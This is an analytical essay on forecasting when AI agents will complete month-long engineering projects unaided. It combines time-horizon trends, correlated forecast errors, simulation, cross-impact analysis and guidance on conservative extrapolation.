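### Defining the event and listing the indicators

A month-long project here is one that takes a skilled engineer about 167 working hours. An agent completes one if it gets no help and the project's maintainers accept the result. The forecast is for the date when agents complete such projects half the time.

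The wording matters because the two best indicators give very different starting points. Faisal reports that the best models can do about a week's work, or 40 hours, on METR's tasks, which is 2.1 doublings short of a month. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. That suggests a horizon of roughly 2.6 hours, which is six doublings short of a month. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a month in July 2027 from the first starting point and in September 2028 from the second.

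OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 46 per cent figure, which is for agents working alone, because the intern works under human direction. The event defined above requires unaided work on real projects, so this forecast starts from 2.6 hours.

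The list should also include less direct indicators, such as compute, investment, revenue, programmers' own speed-up and other people's forecasts. Another is *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's time-horizon method to the WeirdML problems. It found that horizons doubled every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though an AI model estimated how long the problems would take humans.

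Each indicator needs a margin of error. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence. Errors in the level affect the forecast date less than one might expect. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months if horizons double every four months.

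### Drawing the causes and grouping the indicators

A rough diagram is enough:

investment → chips → training runs and experiments → longer time horizons

investment → researchers and training data → better methods → longer time horizons

longer time horizons → revenue and faster research → more investment and better methods

The forecaster then supposes that investment has stopped growing and follows the arrows to see what else would change. Growth in compute would slow once companies had installed the chips already on order, and Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring would slow too. They estimate that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, even if staff numbers kept growing at their old rate.

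| Group | Indicators | Why they belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Investment, compute, staff | Investment pays for all of them |
| Automatically graded tests | METR's horizons, WeirdML horizons, combined indexes | The same models take tests that suit the same training methods |
| Real work | Unaided success inside companies, acceptance by maintainers | The work is messier and people judge more of it |
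| Forecasts | Surveys, markets, timeline models | The forecasters read the same charts |

Counting a group once means averaging within it before comparing it with the others. METR's 3.6 months and WeirdML's 4.8 average 4.2, which the example rounds to one doubling every four months. Evidence from the third group suggests this may be too fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That record covers only four months, but it comes from the group closest to the event.

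### Pooling forecasters who share information

How much the fourth group adds depends on how far the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose three people start from even odds, study some evidence, and each conclude that a milestone has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If they all studied the same evidence, the combined forecast is still 70 per cent. If their evidence was entirely separate, each forecast multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises the combined forecast to 93 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the three count as 1.25 independent forecasters, and the combined forecast is 74 per cent.

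The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues have turned this reasoning into a method. In their model, each forecaster sees part of a common body of information. The less the parts overlap, the further the analyst moves the average forecast away from 50 per cent. In an earlier study, they tested a simpler adjustment of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several standard ways of combining probabilities.

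AI timelines offer no comparable set of settled questions from which to estimate the right adjustment, and forecasters probably share much of their evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every forecaster in the group expected an AI better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. They had all responded to the same METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. For now, it is best to count such a group as a single forecast and leave its average unadjusted.

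### Estimating how far the errors go together

Past misses are the most direct evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The median prediction ran at 84 per cent of the expected pace, so at least half of the predictions fell short. That looks like a shared error, but because all the predictions covered the same few months, they provide only one observation of it, however many there were. A forecaster would need several such rounds to estimate ρ.

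Where old forecasts don't exist, a forecaster can compare changes in the two series instead. Comparing levels would only show that both series rose. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the best WeirdML horizon rose from 6.2 to 8.4 hours, which is less than half a doubling, while its trend implied about one and a half doublings. The forecaster would check whether METR's horizons also fell behind their trend in those seven months, and repeat this for every period in which both series have data.

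Research on combining forecasts provides an outside estimate. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, collected eight studies that averaged forecasts from two different methods, mostly of economic quantities. Averaging reduced the error by 6.6 per cent. Two equally good methods with independent errors would have reduced it by 29 per cent, and a reduction of 6.6 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.74:

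√((1 + ρ)/2) = 1 − 0.066, so ρ ≈ 0.74

Armstrong also cites a study of 111 series in which averaging two extrapolation methods cut the error by 7.2 per cent and averaging five cut it by 16.3 per cent. By the same reasoning, these figures imply correlations of 0.72 and 0.63 between the methods' errors. In these studies, several methods forecast the same quantity. Component trends measure different quantities, so their errors should be less correlated. The example therefore uses a correlation of 0.5, with 0 and 0.9 as checks.

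With enough data, a forecaster can estimate the shared part directly using a dynamic factor model. The model splits the change in each indicator in two:

change in indicator = loading × common factor + the indicator's own part

common factor = φ × its previous value + a new shock

The loading measures how strongly an indicator responds to the common factor, and φ measures how long a shock to the factor lasts. If the changes and the factor all have a variance of 1, two indicators with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Economists use these models to estimate current economic growth from dozens of monthly series.

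AI forecasters have only a few years of data, and new AI models arrive at irregular intervals. That is too little data to estimate accurately how strongly each of many indicators moves with the common factor (its loading). A factor model is good at separating a real slowdown from noise in one indicator. But the usual version assumes that the factor drifts back towards its past average, so it won't predict a permanent stop that has never happened in the data.

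### Simulating the trends jointly

Six doublings at one every four months take two years, so the central forecast is the end of 2028. Suppose that compute, training methods, and the tools and data that fit agents to real projects each contribute two of the six doublings, give or take one. This split is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

In each run of the simulation, the computer draws one random error common to all three trends and one peculiar to each. It multiplies the common error by √ρ and the others by √(1 − ρ), then adds up the results to get a total error of E doublings over the two years. If progress is steady within a run, the agents reach month-long projects after this many years:

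12 / (6 + E)

By the rule for adding correlated errors, the spread of E is 1.7 doublings if the errors are independent, 2.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.9 at ρ = 0.9. The central horizon for the end of 2028 is 167 hours in all three cases. The range with about a two-in-three chance of containing the actual horizon is 50 to 555 hours if the errors are independent and 22 to 1,240 hours at ρ = 0.9.

| Assumption | One run in ten is earlier than | Median | One run in ten is later than | Not reached by end of 2031 |
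|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | June 2028 | End of 2028 | March 2030 | 2% |
| ρ = 0.5 | April 2028 | End of 2028 | March 2031 | 7% |
| ρ = 0.9 | March 2028 | End of 2028 | March 2032 | 11% |
| ρ = 0.5, 15% chance that investment stops growing | May 2028 | February 2029 | February 2033 | 14% |
| The same, plus a 15% chance that progress doubles in speed | April 2028 | January 2029 | December 2032 | 13% |

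An error of three doublings moves the date eight months earlier or two years later, so the range again extends further on the late side.

### When the shared cause weakens or strengthens

The correlation accounts for ordinary forecast errors like those seen before. It doesn't account for a halt in investment growth, which is absent from recent AI data, so the forecaster has to add that possibility separately.

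In the fourth row of the table, investment has a 15 per cent chance of levelling off at the end of 2027. If companies then spent the same amount every year and each dollar bought 30 per cent more compute than the year before, compute would grow at about a quarter of the rate assumed in Kwa's model. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, growth in time horizons would slow by the same proportion.

This moves the median by only two months, since 85 per cent of runs are unaffected, so a forecaster who reports only the median would hardly notice the change. But it doubles the chance that agents still can't do month-long projects at the end of 2031, from 7 to 14 per cent, and moves the late end of the range almost two years later.

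The 15 per cent is a guess, and the seven cases are too selective a sample to give a better figure. But the forecaster can show how much the forecast depends on it. Here, each increase of 10 percentage points in the guess raises the chance of missing 2031 by about 4 points.

The shared cause could also strengthen. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. The last row of the table therefore adds a 15 per cent chance that progress doubles in speed from the end of 2027, which raises the chance of reaching the milestone by the middle of 2028 from 18 to 22 per cent. But METR's 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of Anthropic's acceleration, so adding all of it to the forecast could count some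 of it twice.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, an older tool, works with events instead of trends. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and used it in a board game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card described a possible future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they changed the probabilities of other events by following the instructions on the back of the card. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

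The analyst lists the events, estimates the probability of each, and then estimates how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. The computer picks an event at random, determines whether it occurs, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and continues until it has settled them all. After many runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it occurred. In Gordon's example from the chemical industry, the chance of declining returns on conventional research would fall from 20 to 13 per cent if computers were certain to take over much of chemical research.

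The method also catches contradictions. If event A has probability P(A) and event B has probability P(B), the chance of B given A must lie within these limits:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 85 per cent chance that AI investment keeps growing and a 50 per cent chance that agents complete month-long projects by the end of 2028. The chance that agents complete such projects, given that investment keeps growing, must then be between 41 and 59 per cent. A forecaster who would put it at 70 per cent has to change at least one of the three numbers.

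Gordon acknowledges that the method requires many judgements (90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty) and considers events only in pairs. It also assumes that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones, which he calls "unproved". Later researchers combined it with Delphi, a method of surveying experts in rounds, as in *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (2011), but this does little to address the problem of experts relying on the same information. For trends that move together, cross-impact analysis is most useful with a short list of events that includes the failure of their shared cause, because the simulation leaves out any influence that nobody has listed.

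### How conservative the central forecast should be

None of these tools shows where to centre the range. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) advise forecasters to be conservative, by which they mean staying consistent with everything known about the situation. Several of their 28 guidelines call for caution in extending trends. In ten comparisons where the trend conflicted with causal forces, meaning the influences that should push the series up or down, caution reduced errors by 30 per cent on average. In the only comparison where the forecast period was longer than the historical record, caution reduced errors by 43 per cent.

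Cautious forecasters often damp the trend, so that growth slows gradually. If each doubling in the example took 5 per cent longer than the one before, six doublings would take 27 months instead of 24, and the central date would move to April 2029. Armstrong and colleagues' guideline doesn't clearly support damping here, because data-centre lead times slow growth while AI's help with research speeds it up.

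Armstrong and colleagues found no study in which any of their guidelines made forecasts worse. But caution can still do harm when forecasters apply it without a causal reason, as with solar power. Armstrong's earlier review describes the same danger when people judge exponential growth unaided. He asked 20 business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds, and 13 answered less than a foot. A sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick would be about 110,000 kilometres thick.

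Another guideline, breaking a problem into parts, needs care when trends share a cause. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this partly because errors in the parts are likely to differ in direction and offset each other. Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, report that multiplying separate estimates cut errors by an average of 42 per cent in three studies. But the subjects were estimating quantities such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, and no single event was likely to distort all their estimates at once. A forecaster can still break AI progress into compute, methods and data, since each may be easier to study alone, but shouldn't expect the errors to cancel.

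### An observation named in advance

Benchmark scores could be rising because of general ability or narrow training, and the two explanations lead to different forecast dates. If the cause is general ability, AI performance on real work should improve about as fast as performance on METR's tasks, but if it is narrow training, performance on real work should improve more slowly.

If both horizons double every four months, METR's should grow from 40 to about 113 hours by the middle of 2027, and the one on OpenAI's internal tasks from 2.6 to about 7.4 hours. The forecaster could therefore write down now that, if METR's horizon is above 100 hours by then, an internal horizon above 7 hours would favour general ability, while one still below 4 would favour narrow training and the forecast should move later. An internal horizon between 4 and 7 hours would leave the question open.

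This works only if the tasks stay the same. OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents increasingly complex work, so the success rate could stall even as the agents improve. METR's own open-ended tests provide a second check. Newsroom America reported that the November round produced no useful model-designed evaluations, so even a few in the next round would be informative.

A year of flat investment would test whether spending is the shared cause. If both horizons kept doubling at the old rate, spending would matter less than the diagram implies, and the fourth row of the table would be too pessimistic.

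### Objections to the procedure

Nobody knows the true value of ρ. If seven pairs of past misses have a measured correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. A forecaster can publish results for several values, as in the table, and check whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the exact correlation doesn't matter. This approach doesn't work when the main danger is a shared cause that has never yet varied.

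A range from May 2028 to February 2033 is more useful for some decisions than for others. A company making a ten-year plan that assumes agents will never handle month-long projects can see from the fourth row that the assumption has about an 86 per cent chance of failing by the end of 2031. A company that needs to know whether agents will handle them by the end of 2028 gets a probability of 44 per cent, which is close to even. It can sometimes pay for flexibility, for example with a shorter lease or by hiring in stages. The utilities that ordered reactors ten years ahead of demand had few such options, and a wide range offers little help with decisions like theirs. A narrower range would have been easier to use, but it would have hidden the risk they were taking.

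Forecasters can also discount agreement too heavily. In the earlier example of five signals, a forecaster who treated independent signals as one would get 23 per cent instead of 96. Anyone who discounts an indicator should name the shared cause and explain how it could make that indicator misleading, not just point out that the indicators rise together. Such a cause is harder to name for maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code than for another coding benchmark, so if acceptance rises along with the benchmarks, it should count as nearly a full piece of evidence. This rule doesn't cover causes that nobody has thought of, but a forecaster who widens every range to allow for them will be too cautious whenever the trends are independent.
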